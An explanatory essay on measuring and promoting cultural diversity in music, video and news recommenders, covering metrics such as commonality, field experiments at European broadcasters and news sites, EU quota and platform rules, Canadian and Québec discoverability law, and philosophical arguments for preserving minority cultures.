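Calibration compares a list with the user's past, but the same arithmetic can compare it with any distribution that someone considers ideal. RADio, a set of measures for news recommenders, works this way. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), it makes earlier measures more consistent and takes account of where items appear in the list. It typically uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

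JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where P is the ideal, Q is the list and M is halfway between them. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Position makes a large difference. In a common weighting, the item in slot r counts for 1/log₂(r + 1). Three Finnish songs in a list of ten then make up 20% of the total weight if they are in the last three slots and 47% if they are in the first three.

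Choosing which ideal of diversity to aim for is harder. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), which set out many of the underlying measures, derives different targets from different theories of democracy. One measure, representation, concerns whose views appear in the news. Under a participatory theory, views should appear in proportion to their place in society. Under a deliberative theory, they should appear equally. Under a critical theory, the usual proportions should be inverted, so that the least heard get the most space.

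These ideals would produce very different pages of songs. Suppose 80% of all listening in a country is to songs in English, 19% to songs in Finnish and 1% to songs in Sámi. On a page of ten songs, the first ideal gives eight in English and two in Finnish, and the second gives about three in each language. The third, taken literally, gives nine in Sámi and one in Finnish, and the listener would probably leave after a few songs. A broadcaster can use RADio to measure how far its page is from each ideal, but not to decide which one to aim for.

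The theories also differ on fragmentation, which is how much lists vary between users. In *Recommenders with a mission*, high fragmentation is acceptable under a liberal theory, which stresses each person's own interests. Under the participatory and deliberative theories, it should be low so that people have something in common to discuss.

### Commonality

In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira, Diaz and Born base their measure on this shared experience. They define commonality as the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category of works that editors have chosen.

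They derive it from principles of public service media, including diversity and universality, which means providing common experiences to the whole public. Both principles serve cultural citizenship, which also includes the right of different groups to a visible and dignified presence in the culture. The paper cites the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of black and other ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about black experience. On this argument, recommending Sámi music only to Sámi listeners would not serve the purpose of diversity, however much they enjoyed it, because the rest of society would not hear it.

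The calculation has three steps:

1. For each user, find what fraction of the chosen works appears among the first k items on the list. This is the recall at k.
2. Assume that the user stops after item k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, where γ stands for patience. The user's familiarity F is the average recall over all these stopping points.
3. Multiply the familiarity of all m users: C = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ.

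Suppose editors have chosen five joiks and γ is 0.9. On a long page, a joik in the first slot adds 0.2 to a listener's familiarity, while one in the tenth slot adds about 0.08, because most listeners never reach it.

The multiplication distinguishes commonality from most measures of diversity, which average over users. The table compares two imaginary services.

| Familiarity with the chosen works | Service A | Service B |
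|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Listener 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Listener 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Commonality | 0.064 | 0 |

Service B does better on average but gets a commonality of zero because it leaves out one listener. This fits the principle of universality, but it also means that in a service with a million users, one person who never sees the category brings the score to zero.

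Coverage also depends on the size of the category. If a category contained 1,000 Finnish songs, even a page of ten Finnish songs would cover only 1% of them. The researchers therefore rank the recommenders separately for each category and add up the ranks.

They tested the commonality measure on about 6,000 users of a film-rating site, 19,000 Last.fm users and 7,000 users of a book site. The categories included works by women, independent productions and works from non-Western regions. Recommenders that predicted users' tastes well didn't reliably score well on commonality. The rank correlation between commonality and NDCG, a standard measure of accuracy, was −0.21 for films, 0.45 for music and 0.07 for books.

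The correlation with an existing measure of variety within each list was much higher, at 0.73 to 0.85. This weakens the case for a new measure somewhat, since the old one would rank most of these recommenders in a similar order. But none of them was designed to promote commonality, and the two measures might give different results for a recommender that was.

The paper also tests a simple way to raise commonality. For each slot, the service takes the next song from the user's personalised list with probability p, and otherwise from a list that cycles through the editors' categories. With p at 0.8, about two of our listener's ten songs would come from the editors' categories. In the film data, commonality rose and accuracy fell smoothly as p went down, so a service could choose how much accuracy to give up for more commonality.

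This approach depends on the editors who choose which categories to promote. Ferraro and colleagues want them to answer to "value communities", meaning people who share and know a kind of culture, such as the followers of a genre. They reject choosing under-represented categories by statistics alone, because a category can be rare without being worth promoting. But in the experiments the researchers chose the categories themselves, so the results show how the measure behaves, but not whether accountable editors would choose well.

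### The same mixture for everyone, or a different one for each person

A service scores well on commonality by giving everyone the same varied mix of culture. It could also spread attention over many cultures by giving each person a different one. If ten listeners each have ten slots and the service carries music from ten traditions, it could give every listener one track from each tradition, or fill each listener's slots with a different tradition. Each tradition gets ten slots either way, but only the first arrangement scores well on commonality.

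| | Everyone hears one song from each tradition | Each listener hears ten songs from a different tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual entropy | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Difference between listeners | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Entropy of all listening together | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Commonality of each tradition | Above zero | Zero |

Each of ten traditions can get the same number of plays whether everyone learns a little about all ten or each tradition has one devoted listener.

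The formula for commonality doesn't fully capture the idea of shared experience, because it measures how much of a category each person sees, regardless of which works they see. If ten listeners each heard a different joik in the same slot, the score would be the same as if they had all heard one joik there, but only in the second case could they talk about the song with each other.

Anwar and colleagues tested an algorithm of each kind in a simulation where 1,000 users each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds. Tastes and genres lay along a line, with most users and items near the middle. An item's value to a user was its quality minus its distance from the user's taste. Ordinary recommenders, which relied on what people had already consumed, drew everyone towards the middle without making each person's consumption much more varied.

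The first new algorithm, binned consumption, promotes the items that are most popular compared with others in the same genre. In Finland it might recommend the best-known rap, metal, folk and joik songs to everybody. With this algorithm, each user's consumption became much more varied, but users became more alike. The second, skewed top pick, favours good items far from the mainstream middle. It led mainstream users to explore niche genres on both sides, while users with niche tastes stayed close to what they liked. Each user's consumption became more varied, and users also differed more from one another.

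The second result removes the conflict only up to a point. As with entropy, the total variance of consumption is the variance between users plus the average variance within users. Both parts can grow as long as the total grows, which is possible when most people start out near the mainstream. Once a population's listening is spread as widely as it can be, as in the table above, making each person's listening more varied necessarily makes people's listening more alike.

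Binned consumption gave users about as much value as ordinary recommenders did, but skewed top pick left them about as well off as they would have been with no recommendations. Skewed top pick also used each user's own rough impression of an item's quality, which a real service wouldn't have for a song that hardly anyone has played.

### What public broadcasters have built and measured

Public broadcasters have the clearest reason to use such methods, and several now describe recommendation as part of their public mission. *Recommenders with values*, written by a BBC team, calls the team's recommendations "editorial choices at scale". *Streaming public service television in the age of platforms* mentions a "taste-broadening algorithm" at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, which combines personalisation with editors' choices. At the German broadcaster ZDF, Grün (2023) lists catalogue coverage, novelty,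 diversity and serendipity as measures of public value. ZDF has also tested a bandit algorithm on a row of new programmes that editors used to fill by hand. The algorithm favours programmes that do well but keeps trying less proven ones.

Public streaming services vary in how much they personalise recommendations. Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's research news service, describes a test in which researchers created accounts with different interests on six of these services. BBC iPlayer adapted to the accounts after a few clicks, while the Polish service TVP VOD adapted the least.

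The most informative recent experiment took place at ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. For two weeks in April 2025, Hauck, Huber and colleagues randomly divided 109,318 users of ARD's video service into five groups (*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, 2025). Four of the groups are shown here.

| Source of recommendations | Click rate | Average share of a video played | Share of catalogue recommended | Share from the 2% most popular titles |
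|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% |
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 44.5% |

ItemKNN, the older method that performed fairly well for Finnish music in the Last.fm simulation, had the best engagement, and the widest coverage and lowest popularity bias of the personalised systems. However, its individual lists were the least varied of any group's, while the editors' list was more varied than any personalised one. Personalisation again spread the population's attention more widely but gave each person a narrower selection.

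The comparison puts the editors at a disadvantage because their list stayed the same for two weeks, and one list for everyone can't cover much of a catalogue. Coverage is also easy to score well on, since a programme counts as covered if the service recommends it to just one person. None of the measures records language or origin, so a system could do well on all of them while showing hardly anything in a minority language.

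Human editors don't always favour the less commercial parts of the catalogue either. *Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) uses 2022 data from a large German public video service to compare what was available with what editors and algorithms recommended.

| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos available | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
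| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalised recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Clicks on personalised recommendations | 38% | <1% | 8% | 54% |
| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

The editors and the algorithm both recommended culture at about half its share of the catalogue or less, and the editors favoured entertainment even more than the algorithm did. These editors were choosing for a front page and had no diversity target, so the figures don't refute the case for accountable editors. They suggest that an editor without a clear brief may recommend mostly entertainment.

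### Whether people take up what they are shown

de Zoeten and colleagues conclude that users largely watch what the service recommends, because categories with more recommendations also get more clicks. If so, a broadcaster could increase the audience for culture simply by showing more of it. But editors and algorithms both try to predict what people will click on, so the same pattern would appear if audiences were leading the recommendations. In the ARD experiment, where chance decided who saw what, people clicked on random recommendations only a quarter as often as on ItemKNN's. The search figures are more encouraging, since culture's share of clicks was more than twice as high there as among clicks on recommendations. Some people evidently want it enough to go looking for it.

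News readers can avoid a recommender fairly easily. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of records from a mobile news app. Only 11% of clicks were on articles in that day's recommendation list, compared with 9% expected by chance, and many readers reached articles through headlines, categories and other parts of the app. Even when Park compared equal numbers of recommended and clicked articles, the clicks were more concentrated in a few categories. A broadcaster that measured only its recommendations would therefore overestimate how varied its audience's reading was. Music is probably different when a service plays songs automatically, because the listener has to act to avoid a song.

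### What diversity costs

The 9% loss in the ten-slot example is correct only if the relevance scores are, and they may not be. In ARD's tests on past data, the neural network was about 5% more accurate than ItemKNN by NDCG, but real users watched more of what ItemKNN recommended. Past data are especially poor for testing whether people would like unfamiliar works, because a listener who has never heard joik has no record of liking it.

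Live experiments suggest that the effect of diversity on clicks depends on the method used to increase it. Verachtert and colleagues tested three methods on the Dutch commercial news site NU.nl for two weeks in January 2025. One took articles from each topic in turn, which is a strict form of minimum share. Five-item lists usually covered five topics instead of two, but the click rate fell by about 6%. Another started with twice as many relevant articles as it needed and repeatedly removed the one whose text was most like the others. This made the articles in each list 37% less similar by the team's measure and raised the click rate from 11.6% to 11.9%. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) also found that modest personalisation at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten increased both clicks and diversity, and the newspaper kept the system after the test.

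These gains came from removing repetition within what readers already liked, which is a kind of diversity companies already have a commercial reason to provide. They don't show that a Sámi song would do as well as whatever it replaced in the recommendations. A method that goes further from people's tastes would probably do worse, at least until those tastes have had time to change, and two weeks is too short to find out whether they would.

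Aiming for diversity can also put some users off. *Challenges for Diversity-Focussed News Recommender Systems* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a survey by Pascal Schneiders and Andreas Riedl in which news recommenders designed for diversity were among the most popular kinds overall, but people with the least varied news diets were the least interested in them. These people may find such recommenders patronising and switch them off, so that the benefits go mainly to those who already read widely. Schneiders and Riedl suggest giving users more say in the design. People may be less wary of an unfamiliar song than of an opposing political view, although the survey didn't ask about music.

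### Meeting the target without the diversity

All these methods except the last one on NU.nl rely on labels, which can be wrong. Verachtert and colleagues point out that three articles about the same celebrity could be labelled "General", "Sports" and "Media & Culture". A list containing all three would cover three topics even though every article was about the same person.

A target also gives people a reason to game it. If each page must include four Finnish songs, a record company could register an English-language song as Finnish because one of its writers lives in Helsinki, or add a Finnish chorus to an American-style hit. It could also produce many cheap Finnish songs to fill the slots. There seems to be little published evidence of this so far, perhaps because few services have a diversity target worth gaming. But a good slot on a leading playlist brings so many streams that record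 companies would be strongly tempted.

The service itself can also cheat, by meeting a minimum share with songs at the bottom of the page or by raising its coverage by recommending each obscure work to only one person. Commonality prevents both because it depends on position and on every user. But if the editors' category contained a single joik and everyone got it in the first slot, commonality would be close to 1 even though users had been recommended only one song from an entire tradition.

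Comparing the works themselves, as the most successful method on NU.nl did, makes false labels less useful, but people may not recognise what is measured as diversity. When Verachtert and colleagues surveyed readers afterwards, those who got the less similar lists found them more relevant but rated their variety slightly lower, at 3.48 out of 5 compared with 3.67. The difference in variety ratings could be due to chance, and only about 1.5% of those invited responded. Still, there was no sign that readers had noticed the 37% improvement in the diversity measure.

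## What European and international rules require

A company can adopt any of these methods voluntarily, but EU law doesn't require any of them. It sets a minimum share of European works in the catalogues of on-demand video services, and it requires the largest online platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. EU quotas don't cover music or books, so a music service could fill all ten of the Finnish listener's slots with American songs every day without breaching them.

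### Why the EU regulates culture indirectly

Article 167 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to contribute to "the flowering of the cultures of the Member States", while respecting their national and regional diversity and drawing attention to their common heritage. The EU must also take culture into account when it acts under other parts of the treaties.

The same article allows the EU to fund cultural projects and make recommendations, but not to harmonise national laws for cultural purposes. The EU therefore regulates streaming mainly through its powers over the single market, which exist so that companies can sell across borders. A law based on those powers can include cultural rules, but its central purpose is to let a service that follows one country's rules operate in the others.

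### The 30% quota

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive is the EU's main law on television and on-demand video. As a directive, it sets results that member states must achieve through their own laws. The EU strengthened it in 2018, and according to the European Commission, states had until September 2020 to apply the changes.

Article 13 requires states to ensure that on-demand services have at least 30% European works in their catalogues and give those works prominence, meaning placement that makes them easy to find. "European works" is a legal category based mainly on where a film or programme and its makers come from, and it includes works from some non-EU countries, such as the United Kingdom.

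In its guidelines, the Commission tells states to count titles rather than hours. A film or a season of a series counts as one title. A service that operates in several countries should reach 30% in each national catalogue. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt. States can also waive the rule where a service's theme makes it impractical, as with a service that shows only Japanese animation.

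A service can reach the quota without acquiring any more European works. Suppose 240 of its 1,000 titles are European. It could add 86 European titles, for a total of 326 out of 1,086, or just over 30%. It could also delete 200 non-European titles, leaving 240 out of 800, or exactly 30%. The quota treats all non-European works alike, so the service could meet it by deleting Korean and Nigerian films, which would make the catalogue less varied.

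### From the catalogue to the home page

Suppose another service has 300 European works among its 1,000 titles, so it meets the quota. Its home page has 50 places, and European works fill 5 of them.

| | European works | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| Titles in the catalogue | 300 (30%) | 700 (70%) |
| Places on the home page | 5 (10%) | 45 (90%) |
| Home-page places per 100 titles | 1.7 | 6.4 |

A work from outside Europe is nearly four times as likely to get a place. The prominence rule should reduce this gap, but it doesn't require any particular number of places. The Directive's preamble suggests methods such as a section for European works that users can reach from the home page, a search option, advertising campaigns, and a minimum share of European works in banners. States decide which to require.

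These methods could have very different effects. A search option helps a viewer who already wants a European film, but not one who watches whatever the home page offers. A rule that 15 of the 50 places must go to European works would reach the second viewer too. Such a rule would be a minimum share, with the advantages and drawbacks described earlier.

Personalisation also makes prominence hard to check. An average of five European works per page could mean that every viewer sees five, or that half see ten and the rest see none. An inspector who opens one new account would learn little about what either group sees.

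Under the country-of-origin principle, a service generally follows the rules of the state where it is established. Netflix has its European base in the Netherlands, so Dutch authorities supervise its quota, including for the catalogue it offers in Finland. If Finland required services to reserve home-page places for Finnish films, the rule would normally apply to services under Finnish jurisdiction but not to Netflix.

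The Directive gives states more power over funding. They can require foreign services that target their audiences to contribute to European production, for example through direct investment or payments to a national fund. This money can help create new works, while a catalogue quota only requires a share of the works on offer to be European. According to *EU Commission consultation on the AVMS Directive* (2026), a submission by the Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA), most member states now have such obligations. In March 2026 Belgium's Constitutional Court largely upheld the Belgian scheme against a challenge by Netflix.

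### What is available and what people watch

The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, collects data on what these catalogues contain. According to its *US works dominate European VOD availability*, European works made up 46% of the different titles on video-on-demand services in the EU in June 2025, but only 32% of "presences". A presence is one title in one catalogue, and each country's version of a global service counts as a separate catalogue.

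If a service offers a Finnish film only in Finland and an American film in 25 countries, the Finnish film is one of two titles (50%) but only one of 26 presences (about 4%), because each country's catalogue is counted separately. The underlying report by Grece (2025), *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues*, gives enough detail to calculate how widely works from each region circulate.

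| Origin | Different titles | Presences | Presences per title |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 69,516 (35%) | 565,749 (22%) | 8 |
| Rest of Europe, mainly the UK | 21,830 (11%) | 266,994 (10%) | 12 |
| United States | 65,442 (33%) | 1,214,277 (48%) | 19 |
| Rest of the world | 42,825 (21%) | 508,284 (20%) | 12 |

Europe therefore has no shortage of titles compared with the United States, but its works appear in fewer places, partly because many reach few countries outside the one that produced them.

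The figures also show how little a European quota guarantees to a small country. Grece reports what share of presences in each country are EU works, and what share of those are domestic. Multiplying the two shares gives roughly how many of every 1,000 presences are domestic works.

| Country | EU share of presences | Domestic share of the EU works | Domestic works per 1,000 presences |
|---|---|---|---|
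| France | 36% | 67% | 241 |
| Germany | 30% | 51% | 153 |
| Finland | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Austria | 29% | 5% | 15 |
| Estonia | 14% | 2% | 3 |

A service in Estonia could meet the quota with British, French and German works and offer nothing Estonian. Services in Austria offer many EU works but few Austrian ones. Grece attributes this to works from culturally close neighbours that share a language with Austria. Austrian musicians may face a similar difficulty with German-language listeners.

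What people watch differs even more from what the catalogue offers. informitv, a trade news site, reports the Observatory's 2024 data for Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries, including Finland. European works made up a quarter of viewing time, American works 61%, and works from the rest of the world about 14%. These shares are most comparable to those in the catalogues of subscription services.

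| Origin | Presences on subscription services, June 2025 | Viewing on the four services, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32% | 25% |
| United States | 39% | 61% |
| Rest of the world | 29% | 14% |

Works from outside Europe and the United States seem to show the largest drop from their share of catalogues to their share of viewing. However, the first column covers hundreds of catalogues in 25 countries and the second covers only four services, so the choice of services may explain some of the difference. The viewing figures also leave out national broadcasters' services, where Europeans may watch far more local programmes. European works' share of all on-demand viewing could therefore be well above a quarter.

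### Why the figures don't show what the quota causes

The European share of presences is 32%, just above the legal minimum. Services might have reached the same share without a quota, because they had commercial reasons to commission European series and many governments were subsidising production.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the European share rose from 26% before the rule to 32% after it. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 26%, the quota added six percentage points. If it would have reached 31% anyway, the quota added one. The Observatory's figures would be the same in both cases. A low share doesn't prove that the quota failed, because the share might have been even lower without it.

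The averages also can't show whether services comply. Using the Observatory's data, the SAA lists Bulgaria, Estonia, Greece and Hungary among the countries where European works make up less than 30% of what is available. Some services in those countries may be breaking the rule, but the averages include services that may be exempt. The Observatory also classifies works by their first country of production, which is simpler than the legal definition.

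A better study would compare similar services with and without the quota. Many states were late in applying the 2018 changes, so a researcher could check whether catalogues changed earlier in states that acted earlier. This would still be difficult, because a company such as Netflix follows the law of the state where it is established and may adjust all its European catalogues together. That would leave no unaffected Netflix catalogue in the EU for comparison.

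The study would also need to measure viewing, because a service could meet the quota by adding 86 obscure European films without noticeably changing what people watch. On the four services in the 2024 data, 0.1% of works accounted for 14% of viewing time. An experiment on prominence would be easier, since a service could show some randomly chosen viewers more European works on its home page and record how many they finish.

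None of the Observatory's figures comes from such a comparison. The Media Board (2026), the EU body that brings together national media regulators, says the quotas have proven effective, but the announcement of its position gives no estimate of what would have happened without them. The SAA wants the EU to choose compulsory prominence measures based on how well existing ones perform. Assessing existing measures first would be sensible, provided the assessments measure what viewers do and not just whether a service has added a banner.

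### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including their recommender systems. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria that determine what it recommends and why some count more than others. It must also describe any options users have for changing these criteria. If there are several ways to order recommendations, users must be able to switch between them easily. Small companies are generally exempt.

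Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender, but it doesn't have to be the default. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests.

Whether these articles cover a cultural service depends on whether it counts as an online platform, which the Act defines as a service that stores information supplied by its users and makes it public at their request. YouTube does this with videos. Netflix chooses and licenses its own catalogue, so its main service falls outside the definition.

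| Service | 30% quota | Must explain its recommender | Must offer an option without profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's films and series | Yes | No | No |
| YouTube's videos | No | Yes | Yes |
| Books on Amazon's marketplace | No | Yes | Yes |
| A music service's licensed songs | No | Generally no | Generally no |

A music service may license songs from record companies and also host podcasts that users upload, and the platform rules may then apply to the podcasts. Chatbots are harder to classify. One that searches the web might count as a search engine, but one that names a film from what it learned in training isn't obviously passing on information supplied by a user.

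The Act gives people information and some control, but it doesn't set a cultural aim. A platform could explain that it relies on watch history and popularity, offer a version without watch history, and still recommend no Finnish videos in either version.

Turning profiling off could hurt Finnish works if the platform showed a worldwide list of popular works instead, while a list of works popular in Finland could help them. Either list would satisfy Article 38 as long as it didn't use profiling.

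### The dispute over revising the Directive

The Commission is reviewing the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. One point of disagreement is whether to regulate how services present works to users, as well as what their catalogues contain. The Media Board's July 2026 proposals would bring user interfaces within the Directive's scope and improve the visibility of services of general interest in recommender systems and "emerging AI-driven interfaces".

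Article 7a allows states to require prominence for services of general interest, such as public broadcasters. It concerns whole services, while Article 13 concerns individual works. If a viewer in Finland asks a smart television's AI assistant for something to watch, a rule based on Article 7a might require the assistant to include the streaming service of Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster. It wouldn't necessarily require the assistant to suggest a Finnish film, especially one on Netflix.

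Promoting such services may still help local works indirectly. Grece found that EU productions made up 57% of the different television seasons on free services, many of which belong to broadcasters, compared with 27% on subscription services. But the European share of all presences was 35% on free services and 32% on subscription services, so the benefit may be mainly in television series.

The Media Board wants more consistent rules across the EU, but it also wants each state to decide whether to have a prominence scheme. An AI assistant might therefore have to promote public broadcasters in one country but not in another. Someone would also have to decide what prominence means when an assistant gives a single suggestion instead of a page of 50.

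Authors' societies want stronger rules on European works. The SAA asks for compulsory measures to promote these works and a catalogue quota above 30%, closer to the 50% for broadcasters. It also wants the quota to exclude programmes such as news, sport and game shows, as the broadcasters' quota does. At present, a service could count a season of a cheap European quiz show as one title, just as it would a season of an expensive drama.

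The SAA also proposes limiting the category of European works to those made by humans. Otherwise a company could generate hundreds of cheap films in Europe and use them to fill its quota, provided they met the other conditions. The rule would need to distinguish clearly between films generated by AI and films whose makers use AI for subtitles or visual effects. The SAA represents authors who would gain from all these changes, but the loophole would matter to viewers too.

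The technology industry wants to keep the Directive's present scope. In *Keeping the AVMSD fit for purpose* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, argues that differing national rules on prominence fragment the single market and undermine the country-of-origin principle. A company that sells televisions in 27 countries could face 27 sets of requirements for the home screen. Companies that already personalise pages for millions of users shouldn't find it technically difficult to show different pages in different countries, but they would have to spend money working out and documenting what each country requires.

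That cost weighs more heavily on small services. In Streaming Media's *Not Every Recommendation Is a Trap* (2026), Beyond Mainstream defends specialist streaming services, such as those for horror or Korean drama. It asks for rules in proportion to a service's influence, and argues that a service for enthusiasts isn't comparable to a platform that shapes the choices of a whole continent. The article is about another planned law, the Digital Fairness Act, but the argument also applies to prominence rules. A Korean drama service offers each subscriber a narrow selection but adds to the variety available across Europe, so a uniform rule for every home page could reduce the diversity it was meant to protect.

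The Commission has not yet proposed a text. On 23 November 2026, a Commission vice-president announced that the revision would be delayed until the first quarter of 2027, as Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reports. Parliament and the member states must then agree on the proposal. The previous revision took more than four years, from the Commission's proposal in May 2016 to the deadline for national laws in September 2020. At the same pace, new rules for recommenders and AI interfaces would take effect around mid-2031.

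### The UNESCO Convention and a possible protocol

UNESCO's 2005 Convention on cultural diversity is a binding treaty. Its parties are 160 member states and the EU, according to the IFCCD, an international federation of groups that campaign for cultural diversity. But its binding force is limited. It mainly confirms that states have the right to adopt cultural policies, so a state that subsidises Finnish films, for example, can cite it in its defence. Many of its duties require states only to "endeavour" to do something.

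Enforcement is also weak. States that disagree about the Convention are supposed to negotiate, and may then turn to mediation or conciliation. A conciliation commission can propose a solution, which the parties must consider in good faith but need not accept. The Convention doesn't change states' obligations under other treaties, including trade agreements. The United States isn't a party to it.

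The Convention's supporters want an additional protocol, a further treaty that would apply its principles to digital services and AI. In a 2025 brief to UNESCO, the IFCCD asked for a binding text that explicitly covers AI, discoverability, linguistic diversity and platform transparency. According to the IFCCD, eighteen experts appointed to consider how the Convention should work online had already recommended a protocol.

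The committee that oversees the Convention met in Paris in February 2026 and backed the idea of a protocol. The CDCE (2026), a Canadian coalition of cultural organisations, describes the support as near-unanimous. Accounts of the decision differ slightly. The IFCCD reports that the committee will recommend that the Conference of Parties, where all the treaty's members meet, adopt a protocol. ECCD's *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026), a press release from the European coalitions, refers to support for "the development of" one, which suggests that states may still have to negotiate most of the content. All three organisations campaign for a protocol, so they have reason to present the meeting as a success.

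Several steps remain:

1. The Conference of Parties, which next meets in 2027, has to decide whether to go ahead.
2. States have to agree on a text and adopt it, and it must also pass through UN approval procedures.
3. Individual states have to ratify the protocol before it binds them.

In 2025 the CDCE expected that a protocol could be adopted as early as 2029. The February vote may speed up adoption, but ratification would take longer. Meanwhile, states are revising the guidelines for applying the existing Convention online. These could influence national policies sooner than a protocol, though they wouldn't create new treaty obligations.

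### Canada and Québec

Canada has gone further than the EU in regulating recommendation itself. Its Online Streaming Act of 2023 covers video and audio services. In May 2026, the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2026), defined content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, even when they are not actively looking for it. Under this definition, the service with 300 European titles in its catalogue but only 5 on its home page could not rely on the catalogue alone to make them discoverable.

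The CRTC expects services to put Canadian and Indigenous works in their ordinary recommendations and playlists, not only in a separate Canadian section. It also expects them to measure how often they show these works and how often people choose them. It set no industry-wide target because there is no widely accepted way to measure visibility. Each service will instead have its own conditions, and the CRTC plans to review the results after three years of reporting.

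Québec's law could lead to a quota for French-language content. *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025) includes a right to discover and access original French-language cultural content. The government can set the amount or proportion of this content that platforms must offer and regulate how they recommend it. The criterion is language, so a song in French from Senegal could count, as could one from Montréal. Plante (2026) reports in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* that the Parti Québécois proposed a 30% requirement for large platforms during the September 2026 election campaign.

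Neither system was fully operating by late August 2026. Blakes' *CRTC Establishes New Frameworks for Discoverability and Canadian Programming Expenditures* gives autumn 2026 as the planned time for consultations on each service's conditions, but in August the CRTC was still settling the dates. Québec's law had passed in December 2025 but was not yet in force. Law professor Michael Geist, a critic of the law, explains in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S* (2026) that the government still had to set up an office and write the regulations.

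The American technology industry objects to the Québec law as a trade barrier. CCIA's *Trade Implications of Québec’s Cultural Sovereignty Streaming Act, Bill 109* (2025) criticises the law's broad scope and detailed demands on US companies. Geist objects that services might meet a French quota by removing English-language works, just as the invented video service could meet the European quota by deleting 200 titles. He also considers the law unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal responsibility, and expects the federal government to oppose it in court.

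Canada's streaming rules contributed to the collapse of its trade talks with the United States in August 2026, according to *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (Karadeglija, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that American demands would have limited Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language. Geist notes that the United States denied that French was a concern. The CRTC decided to continue with its rules anyway.

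## Whether cultural diversity is worth preserving

Quotas and treaties that protect cultural diversity rest on the assumption that it deserves protection. If a listener in Finland would most enjoy ten American songs, there needs to be a reason to replace one with a Finnish or Sámi song. Philosophers have offered several reasons, not all of which support choosing the same songs.

### Diversity as good in itself

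Article 1 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) calls cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature" because it is a source of exchange, innovation and creativity. This is an argument from usefulness, although the comparison with biodiversity can sound like a claim that diversity is valuable in itself. The argument gives no reason to object to a world with fewer traditions if that world is just as creative.

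Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, argues that the comparison between cultures and species is unsound. When a species disappears from a food chain, others may die out too, but it is hard to name anything outside Sámi culture that would collapse if people stopped singing joik. Conservationists protect the panda as a species and care little about how any one panda lives, whereas the usual case for protecting cultures starts from the interests of individual people. People can also choose to change their cultural practices, as a Sámi teenager might by singing in English, while an animal can't choose its species.

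In 1998 the Dutch philosopher Albert Musschenga argued that minority cultures have intrinsic value. As Heyd summarises the argument, cultures enrich human life through their beauty, elegance, simplicity or uniqueness, and they keep this value even when they lose ground to other cultures. If we have reason to preserve things with this kind of value, a majority has reason to help minority cultures survive, even if it gains nothing.

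The argument is weakest where it moves from the value of cultures to a duty to preserve them. We can't preserve everything valuable, so someone would have to judge which cultures are beautiful or unusual enough, and a streaming company is poorly suited to that. If the value lies in beauty, recordings may preserve much of it. Heyd describes an "archival motive", the wish to document forms of life because they existed, and notes that people with this motive accept the disappearance of those forms of life as living practices. A catalogue with 10,000 joiks could satisfy that motive even if nobody played them. Intrinsic value is therefore a better reason to keep works in the catalogue than to put them on the home page.

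### Culture as the setting for choice

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka starts from individual freedom instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) sets out the argument of Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), which runs roughly as follows:

1. To direct their own lives, people need a range of options that mean something to them.
2. A culture supplies such options, so it is a "context of choice".
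3. People's identity and self-respect depend partly on their own culture, so another culture is not a full substitute.
4. Members of minorities have less secure access to their culture, through no choice of their own.
5. Justice requires society to make up for disadvantages that people didn't choose.

Kymlicka concludes that minorities have a claim to special protection. The argument concerns a "societal culture", which Kymlicka, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines by its "meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities". Those activities include school, work and worship. A music service affects only a small part of them, and schooling in Northern Sámi probably matters much more to Sámi culture than any music service's home page.

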